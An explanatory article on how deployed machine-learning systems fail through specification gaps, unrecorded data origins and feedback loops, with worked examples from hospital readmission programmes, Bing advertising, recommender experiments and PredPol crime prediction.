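# Specification gaps, unrecorded data origins and feedback loops as causes of failure in deployed machine learning

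## How a deployed model is specified, trained and retrained

In machine learning, a program fits a rule to recorded examples, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The fitted rule is called a model. Banks use models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to predict whether a defendant will return for trial, and hospitals to predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A model is deployed once people or other software act on its predictions.

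A deployed model can fail even when its software runs exactly as written. One cause is a specification gap, in which the written requirements, the training target and the tests differ slightly from what the people responsible want. Another is missing data provenance, meaning that nobody recorded where the data came from, who collected it, how and under what terms. A third is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data that people later use to train or test it.

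### From a target to a retrained model

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes most decision systems as a short pipeline. Somebody first chooses a target Y, a quantity unknown at decision time, such as whether a borrower will repay. For past cases, the recorded value of Y is the label. Each case also has features X, the facts available at decision time, such as income or earlier debts. Training searches for a function f whose output f(X) is close to the labels across the past cases. For a new applicant, the system computes f(X), and the bank's action depends on whether the result is above or below a threshold.

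The target is often a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a person's real capacity to repay from the credit score that goes into the model and the repayment that the lender later observes, both of which measure that capacity imperfectly.

Before deployment, developers set some labelled cases aside and score the model on them. The two most important properties to check on these held-out cases are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random person who had the outcome got a higher score than a random person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Calibration is how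 well the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. In a well-calibrated model, about 40% of the people with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. Neither measure does much to reveal flaws in the data files, because the held-out cases come from the same files as the training cases. Models with equal scores can also behave quite differently in use, which researchers call underspecification.

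Scotland's health service uses a tool named SPARRA to score patients' risk of emergency admission, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how its fourth version reached doctors. The developers trained the model inside a secure data environment and could not take it out, because a trained model can leak details of the patients in its training data. To rebuild it elsewhere, they rewrote the data transformations from scratch, checked that every feature matched, and trained the model again. Differences in computers and software ruled out an exact copy, so they compared the new model's discrimination and calibration with the original's. General practitioners could already see the scores from version 3 and may have acted on them, so the records for version 4 came from patients whose care version 3 may have altered.

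After deployment the outcomes arrive, sometimes months later. The organisation logs each outcome beside the features it had at the time of prediction. Periodically it retrains the model, which means fitting it again on the newer log and deploying the result.

A specification gap usually arises at the start, with the choice of target, but a badly chosen threshold or test can also create one. People can fail to record data origins both when they collect data and when they log results. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes a subtle example of the origin problem. A doctor who suspects that a patient is getting worse orders an unplanned blood test, and the model uses the fact that the test was ordered as an input. This may well improve its predictions. But a hospital that wants a warning before the doctor suspects anything has to trace where the inputs came from,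 or the accuracy figure will be misleading. A feedback loop starts when someone acts on a prediction and closes when the model is next retrained or tested.

### Bugs, attacks and outside change

An ordinary bug is a place where the code departs from what the programmer meant, for instance by reading a weight in pounds as kilograms. Correcting that line fixes the problem, but a specification gap has no such line to correct.

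*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, sorts failures by intent. Intentional failures are caused by an adversary, while in unintentional ones the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe" outcome. One of its examples of poisoning, where the attacker plants bad training data, is an experiment on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, in which malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The catalogue also lists Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016, under poisoning. That seems right, but Tay is a borderline case, because the hostile messages did their damage only through a feedback loop in which Tay's past conversations trained its future ones.

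Distribution shift is a much broader term that covers any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, whatever the cause. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, separate shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by the model's own deployment. Medicine has many outside causes of shift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changes in standards of care, treatment options, patients' preferences and the way hospitals measure and register things. The two kinds of shift may look alike on a monitoring chart, because predictions and outcomes drift apart in both. Retraining on fresh data is the natural remedy for an outside change, but it may cause the harm if the model itself caused the change.

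### A worked example: telephone calls after discharge

Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients readmitted within 30 days of discharge. It trains a model on past records to predict readmission, and nurses call every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. One group of 1,000 patients a year has a 40% risk of readmission without a call and a 20% risk with one. Each year the hospital retrains the model on the latest year's records.

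| Year | Predicted risk in use | Calls? | Readmissions per 1,000 | Risk after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no model yet | no | 400 | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 200 | 20% |

The calls stop in year 2 because they reduced readmissions in year 1. As a result, two hundred people return to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and the next retraining brings the calls back for a year. Pooling the data from years 0 and 1 would still stop the calls in year 2, because the average readmission rate over those years is exactly 30%, which does not exceed the threshold.

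*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for interventions that grow smoothly with the score. Successive models swing between two values indefinitely if the response to the score is steep enough, and settle on a value that already contains the effect of the intervention if it is gentle enough. Liley and colleagues consider neither outcome desirable. In their example, the risk of flu looks low after a year of widespread vaccination, and a naive reading of the new data is that nobody needs the vaccine. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is a recent contribution to a larger theory of when repeated retraining settles at all.

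The set-up is realistic. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, report that hospitals often use a fixed cut-off to decide who gets such help, such as a score above 10 on the LACE index of readmission risk. At the Mayo Clinic, according to *Overcoming challenges in real‐world evidence generation*, a score of at least 59 on a related index was one of the conditions for a nurse's home visit and regular telephone calls for up to six months. The halving of risk is invented, and real programmes may do much less. Baecker, Meyers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure*, followed 26,128 patients and found that a case manager's call within seven days was not associated with fewer readmissions.

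Now for the specification. The hospital asked for "risk of readmission" and never stated whether it meant risk with a call or without one. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four things that a patient's risk can mean when treatment may follow the prediction. Write T for the day of readmission and V for the day of the call, and suppose that in year 1 the nurses call everyone in the group promptly. The same patients then have four different risks:

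- Ignoring treatment, P(T ≤ 30): readmission within 30 days, whatever care comes in between. The answer is 20%.
- Composite, P(min(T, V) ≤ 30): readmission or a call, whichever comes first. The answer is 100%.
- While untreated, P(T ≤ 30 and T < V): readmission before any call. The answer is close to zero.
- Hypothetical, P(T ≤ 30) in a world where nobody calls: 40%.

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the hypothetical risk can guide the decision to start a treatment, because the other three depend on who already gets treated. Their example of confusing these risks is QRISK3, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers excluded people already on statins but ignored statins that patients started later. A doctor who reads its output as the risk without treatment will therefore underestimate that risk, and may undertreat. In *Treatment Drop-in*,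 Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out that anyone who uses a model to decide on treatment is assuming that it predicts untreated risk, even if nobody has said so. They cite a pneumonia model in which patients who also had asthma did better than the rest. The hospital was sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the model's builders had originally ignored that policy.

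The hospital's records don't show which patients got a call. This omission is realistic, as *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that interventions may go unrecorded. An analyst who opens the year 1 file finds a group with a 20% readmission rate and no sign that the rate depends on a nurse's calls. Held-out cases from the same year confirm the 20% rate, and the retrained model is perfectly calibrated for this group.

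Fixing only one of the two gaps would not expose the loop. If the hospital adds a column for calls but keeps plain readmission as the target, 20% is still correct for that target, and nobody has a reason to look at the column. If it redefines the target as the risk of readmission without a call but keeps no record of calls, nobody can tell which rows fit the definition.

Closing both gaps makes the problem visible, but the hospital still lacks the readmission rate without calls, because every patient in the group got a call in year 1. Statisticians often correct for uneven treatment by giving extra weight to untreated patients of the kinds that seldom went untreated. Chen and colleagues note that this fails under a strict cut-off, which leaves no untreated patients to weight. The hospital could pause the calls for a while, though it would then have to furlough or redeploy the nurses, or it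 could withhold calls from some patients at random. If 10% of the 1,000 patients get no call, about 40 of those 100 return, along with 180 of the other 900. That is 220 readmissions, 20 more than if everyone were called, but the hospital learns that the rate without calls is still about 40%. If the data has no column for calls, the hospital sees only the pooled rate of 22% and stops the calls anyway, so the extra readmissions achieve nothing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run models in practice, adds that ethical, regulatory or clinical considerations can restrict the use of such untreated groups.

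### Kinds of feedback loop

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and sorted the loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision changes:

- Sampling loop: the decision changes who turns up next time, as when people with foreign accents give up on a speech assistant that misunderstands them.
- Individual loop: the decision changes the person, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions.
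- Feature loop: the decision changes a recorded fact about the person, as when a borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises.
- Outcome loop: the decision changes the result before anyone observes it, as when a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default.
- Model loop: the decision determines which cases enter the training or test data, as when an employer learns about the skills only of those it hired.

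The readmission example is an outcome loop. Several loops can run at once, and lending plausibly has all five. People can also act strategically in any of the first three, although most published examples involve individual and feature loops. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview.

None of these loops is harmful by definition. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with two groups of users, one less interested than the other in the item on offer. Under a sampling loop, the less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, and a feature loop corrected the error because each round of clicks brought in more accurate information. The labels "positive" and "negative" loop do not help distinguish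 these cases, because engineers use them for loops that amplify or dampen a change, other people use them for good or bad results, and the two usages often conflict.

It is more useful to distinguish predictions that bring about the predicted outcome from predictions that prevent it. The readmission forecast is self-negating because a high score triggers the call, and the call keeps the patient at home. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the self-fulfilling kind with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Doctors do not offer it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. He and others like him go without the machine and die, and after retraining the model predicts 0%. The machines may have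 improved in the meantime, but the data cannot show this because no such patients are treated with them.

Accuracy is a poor guide to which of these is happening. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that rations palliative radiotherapy by predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they are denied the treatment, even though they respond to it best. Their survival falls further below that of other patients, and the model's AUC after deployment is as good as before or better.

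The opposite happens in the readmission example. Add a second group of 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, whom the nurses never call. Before the calls begin, a model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. In the first year of calls, the AUC drops to 0.60, even though 200 people avoid a return to hospital. A manager who watched only the AUC would scrap the programme. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, in their simplified setting, that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it can stay calibrated only if acting on it changed nothing.

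Some self-fulfilling predictions make medical records less informative without harming the patient. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a prediction leads doctors to withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway, it does not harm that patient. But the records do not show whether treatment would have prevented the death.

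### Selective labels

Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome from being recorded. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and police mostly record crime in the places they patrol. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have appeared in court or committed another crime, which are the outcomes that courts' risk tools predict. The readmission records contain an outcome for every patient, but they also don't show what would have happened to a called patient without the call.

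Retraining only on the cases that have outcomes can move a model away from its best setting. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, which can be put in terms of lending. Suppose every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature x equal to −1, and the rest have x equal to +1. The lender's score is θx, where training can set θ anywhere from 0 to some maximum B, and everyone with a score of at least 0 gets a loan. If the lender could see outcomes for all applicants, the best θ would be 0, and everyone would get a loan. But if it starts with any θ above 0, it rejects everyone with x = −1 and sees repayments only from people with x = +1. A larger θ always fits those records better, so retraining pushes θ to B. The lender keeps rejecting 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its records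 show a perfect repayment rate. The lender's selection alone causes this failure, since no applicant changes in response to the model.

The correction is harder when the decision-maker knew things that were not recorded. A judge may release one of two defendants with identical paperwork because of something that came up in the courtroom, so the released defendant's outcome is a poor guide to what the detained one would have done. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers, and only for some measures of error. A single estimate requires two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded facts, the selection of those whose outcomes are observed is effectively random. The second is that everyone had some chance of being selected. A lender that rejects everyone below a strict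 cut-off violates the second assumption, because it never observes whether those applicants would have repaid.

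## Advertising systems that learned from the clicks they caused, to 2015

Engineers of large web systems encountered feedback loops early because they often retrained their models on data that their own pages had produced. Search advertising is the standard example. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing chose which adverts to display. For each query, a model estimated the probability q that the user would click on a given advert in a given position. The engine scored each placement by multiplying q by the advertiser's bid, the most that advertiser would pay for a click, and filled the page to maximize the total score. Each position had a minimum score, called the reserve. Adverts that missed the reserve for the prominent "mainline" positions could still appear in the less visible sidebar.

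The engine recorded clicks only on the adverts it displayed, and the next model was trained on that record, creating a feedback loop like the one in lending.

### Two equally good adverts

Suppose adverts A and B carry the same bid, and 6% of the people who notice each advert click on it. The page has two positions. Everyone notices the top one, and half of users notice the one below. At launch the model estimates the same click rate for both adverts, and the engine breaks the tie by putting A on top.

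Over 10,000 pages, A collects 600 clicks and B collects 300. If the engineers train the next model on clicks per display, it estimates click rates of 6% for A and 3% for B. A keeps the top position, the next 10,000 pages produce the same rates, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the company then introduces a reserve that, at this bid, requires an estimated click rate of at least 4%, B drops off the page. B gets no more clicks, so its estimate stays at 3% indefinitely, and its advertiser loses all its traffic because of the tie-break that put A on top.

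Recording the position of each advert would not be enough to fix this. Because A was always on top and B always below, the engineers still could not tell whether B was a worse advert or people overlooked the lower position. If the engine had swapped the order at random on half of the pages, each advert would have had 300 clicks from 5,000 displays on top and 150 from 5,000 below. The engineers could then have seen that the adverts were equal and that the lower position halved the clicks. The specification also had a gap, since somebody asked for a "click rate" without saying in which position.

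*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a team that went through roughly this sequence. The developers first trained on features distorted by ranking, and later ran a programme of randomised rankings to measure the distortion. Correcting for position bias may be hard to justify within a company. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) argues that the correction can spread attention more evenly across a shop's products without increasing user engagement in the short term.

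Real logs are messier than this example. Bottou and colleagues considered giving Bing's click model a new input. To predict clicks on the second mainline advert, it would also use the estimated click probability of the top one. They compared 2,000 pages where that estimate was below 15% with 2,000 pages where it was higher, and then split both groups by the existing estimate for the second advert. These are the click rates on the second advert:

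| Estimate for top advert | All pages | Low estimate for second advert | High estimate for second advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, a strong top advert seems to help the advert below it, but within each of the other two columns it seems to harm it. This is probably because people searching for something to buy click more on every advert, and both estimates are higher for those searches.

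Bottou and colleagues thought the new input would probably make click predictions more accurate. But it would also lower the predictions for second adverts on commercial searches, which would push some of those adverts into the sidebar and probably lose the company clicks and money. The change would still have scored better in a test of accuracy on held-out data.

### Loops and dependencies that nobody declared

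In 2015 Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers published a catalogue of such problems, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. "Technical debt" is a software engineering term for the later maintenance costs of building something quickly. The two adverts are an example of what Sculley and colleagues call a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences which data it is later trained on. In theory the right tool is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries an uncertain option to learn its value. Sculley and colleagues warn that these algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of options in a real system, and suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data away from the model's influence.

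In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. When engineers improve the first system, users click differently on the reviews, so the second system's training data change even though nobody modified that system. The two systems can belong to different companies, like two trading models that react to each other's orders. These loops are harder to notice if they work slowly, for instance because engineers rarely retrain the models.

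Feedback loops can also arise unintentionally inside one company. A team writes its model's predictions to a shared file, and another team starts using the file without telling the first. Sculley and colleagues call the second team's system an undeclared consumer. Suppose that system runs the home page and promotes products with high predicted click rates. The promotion brings clicks, the clicks enter the first team's training data, and the predictions rise. The first team has no record that the home page uses its scores, so it will probably attribute the rise to demand. Access restrictions on the file would prevent this. Without them, engineers with a deadline tend to use the most convenient signal.

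Unstable data dependencies can also cause trouble. These are inputs to a model that can change without warning, often because another team owns them. If an upstream score has always been too high, the model that uses it has probably adapted to the error, and correcting the score without notice will make the model's predictions worse. A frozen copy of the input prevents unexpected changes but slowly goes out of date.

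An underutilised dependency is an input that adds almost no accuracy but can still break the model. In the paper's example, a company renumbers its products and keeps both the old and new numbers as features. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products. Engineers can find such inputs by leaving out one feature at a time and checking whether the model gets worse.

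Dependencies in code are easier to find than dependencies in data because compilers and linkers trace them automatically. If an engineer deletes a function that another part of the program calls, the program will usually fail to build. Data has no such safeguard, and a model will still run if the meaning of a column of numbers changes. Tools for tracing data dependencies existed in 2015, including one that required engineers to annotate every data source and feature, but they were far less common than compilers and linkers.

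Sculley and colleagues rely on engineering experience and thank their colleagues for "accumulated folk wisdom". They do not count feedback loops or estimate the harm the loops caused. The one dramatic loss they cite, $465 million in 45 minutes at the trading firm Knight Capital, apparently came from obsolete experimental code, not feedback. The paper is good evidence that experienced engineers kept running into these problems, but it gives very little indication of how common or severe the problems were.

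One of its monitoring suggestions is to check that predicted and observed outcomes have the same distribution. This check helps catch sudden changes in the world, but it would miss the feedback loop in the advert example because the predicted and observed click rates there agree exactly.

### Detecting feedback by adding noise

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed a way to find feedback loops without knowing in advance where they are. Their example is a search engine that predicts which results are "newsy". In the training data, newsy results have high click rates. When the engine starts to feature results that its model predicts are newsy, the better placement brings them more clicks, which raises the model's next predictions for them. If this were the only possible feedback path, engineers could switch off the featuring rule for a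 small sample and compare it with the rest, but nobody can list every path in a company where many models feed into one another.

It doesn't help to check whether today's predictions correlate with tomorrow's. They nearly always do, because a result that is newsy today will often be newsy tomorrow. Wager and colleagues therefore define feedback as a causal effect. Write ŷₜ for today's prediction about one search result, ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] for tomorrow's prediction if the system publishes ŷₜ today, and ŷₜ₊₁[∅] for tomorrow's prediction if the system had never published any. Then

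feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅].

Nobody can observe the second term in a live system. The method gets around this in three steps:

1. Compute today's prediction ŷₜ, draw a small random number ν, and publish ŷₜ + ν.
2. Keep a record of ν, and compute tomorrow's prediction in the usual way.
3. Check whether tomorrow's predictions depend on ν.

Because ν comes from a random number generator, it is unrelated to news, seasons or users' tastes. It can affect tomorrow's prediction only if publishing today's prediction changed something in the world.

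In the linear case, each extra unit in today's published prediction adds β units to tomorrow's:

ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ₊₁[∅] + β(ŷₜ + ν).

The estimate of β is then the slope of an ordinary regression of tomorrow's predictions on the noise, Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) / Var(ν). Its standard error is about s/(σ√n), where n is the number of predictions, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and s is that of tomorrow's predictions. Wager and colleagues reduce s by first subtracting from tomorrow's predictions the values expected given today's. If s is then 0.5, σ is 0.1 and n is 100,000, the standard error is about 0.016, and a β of 0.05 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. With half as much noise, the engineers would need four times as many predictions for the same precision.

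The method assumes that feedback adds an amount that depends only on the published prediction, so an excellent result and a terrible one with the same score must get the same boost. It also assumes that a prediction about one search result does not affect later predictions about another, which is doubtful when results compete for space on a page. The simple formula for the standard error also requires the predictions to be independent.

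In the linear case the model's weights stay fixed, so the loop runs through the features and not through retraining. Researchers later found ways to estimate feedback from successive retrainings. When the feedback is nonlinear, the method can recover the shape of the feedback curve but not its overall height, so it would miss a boost that is the same for every prediction.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on data from a classifier then in use at a search engine. Engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other models and worried about creating feedback loops. The researchers used about 100,000 logged cases, half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback. They created the feedback with half a dozen rules that raised certain features after a positive prediction. Over five simulated periods, they added noise to the predictions with a standard deviation of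 0.1 on the log-odds scale, where an increase of 0.1 turns a prediction of 50% into about 52.5%.

The method recovered the approximate shape of the planted feedback, even though the rules broke the assumption that feedback simply adds to the prediction. On average, this feedback was well within the classifier's ordinary noise. The result is encouraging for the method, but it cannot show whether the live search engine had any feedback, because nobody measured feedback there.

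Noise also makes the published predictions slightly worse. For the linear case, Wager and colleagues compare the expected squared error from ignoring feedback, β²E[ŷ²], with the error from estimating and removing it, Var(β̂)E[ŷ²] + σ². With the numbers above and an average squared prediction of 4, the error from correcting is 0.011 for both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The error from ignoring the feedback is 0.010 when β is 0.05, so the company may as well not correct for it, but rises to 0.040 when β is 0.1.

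### Reusing logged random decisions

Randomness in a live system can also show how a different system would have performed. Bottou and colleagues wanted to learn this from past data because a controlled experiment at Bing typically took a couple of months and required engineers to build the new version first.

Suppose the engine picks a high reserve at random on 20% of pages and a low one on the other 80%. The engineers want to know how many clicks they would get if half of the pages had the high reserve. They give each high-reserve page in the log a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, give each low-reserve page a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and take the average. In general, the estimate is

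(1/n) Σ yᵢ P\*(dᵢ)/P(dᵢ),

where yᵢ is the number of clicks on page i, dᵢ is the decision the engine made there, and P and P\* are the probabilities of that decision under the old and new policies. The log has to include the random draw, or nobody can compute the weights later. And if the engine never used the high reserve, P is zero and the log has nothing to reweight, which is the same obstacle that a lender with a strict cut-off faces.

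At Bing, the researchers multiplied the mainline reserves on each page by a random factor that averaged 1 and usually fell between 0.52 and 1.74. From a single log of 22 million pages, collected over five weeks, they estimated how many adverts, clicks and dollars per page Bing would have had at many different reserve levels. To check the estimates, they ran a second set of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results matched closely. Randomizing the reserves slightly increased the number of mainline adverts compared with untouched pages, but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. The estimates became very uncertain outside the range of reserves tried in the experiment.

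A more serious limitation is that the estimates leave out slow reactions. The experiment assigned each page view at random regardless of the user, so it measured what would happen "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". People who see too many irrelevant adverts can learn to ignore adverts altogether, and such effects take weeks to build up. Bottou and colleagues advise tracking proxies for satisfaction alongside revenue, such as human ratings of advert relevance. They also work out how advertisers might adjust their bids after a very small change to the system, but they had not yet extended this analysis to users.

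### How large the loops are in live recommender systems

Systems that recommend videos or products also train on choices they influenced. Most studies of the long-run effects are simulations, and many find substantial effects. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each simulated person consumed a less varied set of items over time, under every recommender and on every dataset tested. But a simulation's results depend on what its designers assume about users, and *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) warns that results are often contradictory because datasets and methods differ.

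*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a rare live experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. A one-week campaign in 2022 used clips of celebrities telling late-night viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group got a reminder, against 2% of the second.

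The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use was still 0.8% to 1.0% higher in the six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference faded until it was no longer detectable. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed a taste for celebrity content that the recommender had been underserving, and that it then kept recommending such content.

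The changes in the feed were small. The largest was in games videos, whose share of recommendations rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%, a relative increase of about 4%. In a typical feed of 400 videos a day, that is less than one extra games video. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in relative terms after the campaign, which is somewhat surprising if the system had learned that users liked celebrities. These are averages over everyone in the boosted group, most of whom never got a reminder, so the changes for those who did were probably larger.

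It is also hard to tell how much of the lasting effect came from the recommender. Users played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, so their own behaviour had changed too. Because the platform randomised the reminders but let the recommender learn from both groups, the experiment cannot fully separate a new habit from a feedback loop. An effect of about 1% on total use is large for a single short clip, but small compared with what many simulations would suggest.

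Companies usually compare recommendation algorithms with an A/B test, which gives one algorithm to some users and a rival algorithm to others. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, explain that a feedback loop can distort this comparison, because both algorithms usually train on the same clicks and each benefits from data the other generated. If the new algorithm tries out fresh videos and finds some good ones, the old algorithm soon recommends them too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. In the worst cases in their simulations, the test overstated the rate at which users accepted an algorithm's recommendations almost tenfold.

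Brennan and colleagues also found signs of this leak in a live test that boosted recent content in some countries. Among countries without the boost, those whose viewers had more similar tastes to viewers in the boosted countries watched more recent content. Among the boosted countries, the correlation was close to zero. They caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous, and it does not measure how much the leak distorted the test's result. Training each algorithm on separate data would stop the leak, but each would have less data to learn from, which might reduce one's performance more than the other's.

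The obvious remedy for these feedback loops is to show people some items that the model is unsure about. In a live test described in *Online Matching* (2023), a system explored a tenth of a pool of roughly ten million new videos using 6% of user traffic, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. But *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) points out that an ordinary A/B test cannot capture the benefit, because the videos that exploration discovers also become available to the control group. A manager who relies on such a test will see only the small loss, which makes exploration difficult to justify.

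## Crime prediction trained on where police had patrolled, from 2016

Police patrols create selective labels much as lenders do, because officers find street crime only in the places they visit. In the 2010s many American police departments bought software that used records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. The best-known product was PredPol. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, traces its algorithm to military-funded research at the University of California, Los Angeles, on forecasting casualties and insurgent activity in Iraq. Two of the researchers, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler, started a company based on the work in January 2012.

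PredPol divides a city into small boxes and predicts the rate of crime in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μₙ is the box's background rate and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Over all later days, one recorded crime adds θ expected crimes to the forecast.

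The model's only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. The news site The Markup (2021) reported the company's argument that an algorithm without race data could not violate civil rights as other systems had. But the model has a specification gap unrelated to race data, because it predicts where police will record crime, while a police department wants to know where crime will happen.

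### The Oakland simulation

To measure this gap, researchers need an estimate of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug offences in Oakland, California, because health surveys ask people about drug use. They combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square for extra patrols.

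Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm mostly flagged squares that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

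That result involves no feedback, because the algorithm used only real police records. Lum and Isaac added feedback in a second simulation. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes observed there by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later days. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

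The 20% figure is an assumption. The simulation shows what the algorithm does if officers find more crime where it sends them, but it can't show whether they do. The simulated deployment also never happened, because Oakland's police turned the software down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported.

Critics also pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home, and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied to both points in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. About 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and most drug use happens indoors, so Lum considers home addresses a reasonable guide. The feedback result does not depend on the addresses. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because an independent measure of it existed. Isaac adds that a PredPol lobbyist had included it in a list of predictable crimes sent to the San Francisco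 police. The first objection seems to me more serious for the racial comparison, because about a third of the incidents were not possession and street dealing may well cluster far from where users live.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a much simplified version of PredPol, with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one recorded in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the corresponding area. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

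The goal is to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. The model assumes that a patrol finds crime at exactly the true rate, which favors the software.

Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to

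x^(n_A − 1) (1 − x)^(n_B − 1).

The crime rate does not appear in this formula and affects only how quickly the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, but if it starts with many, the share stays close to where it began. Ensign and colleagues used two parts of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents in their simulations. If crime in the two areas were equal, the first would still get about 62% of patrols in the long run, give or take 1.5 percentage points. New records do not correct the error because an area that gets 62% of patrols also produces, on average, 62% of new records.

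Now suppose that the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%. If x is the current share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

At x = 50%, 47.6% of new balls are red, so the share of red balls starts to fall towards the correct value. But at x = 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, so the share falls past that value and can settle only at zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all patrols eventually go to B.

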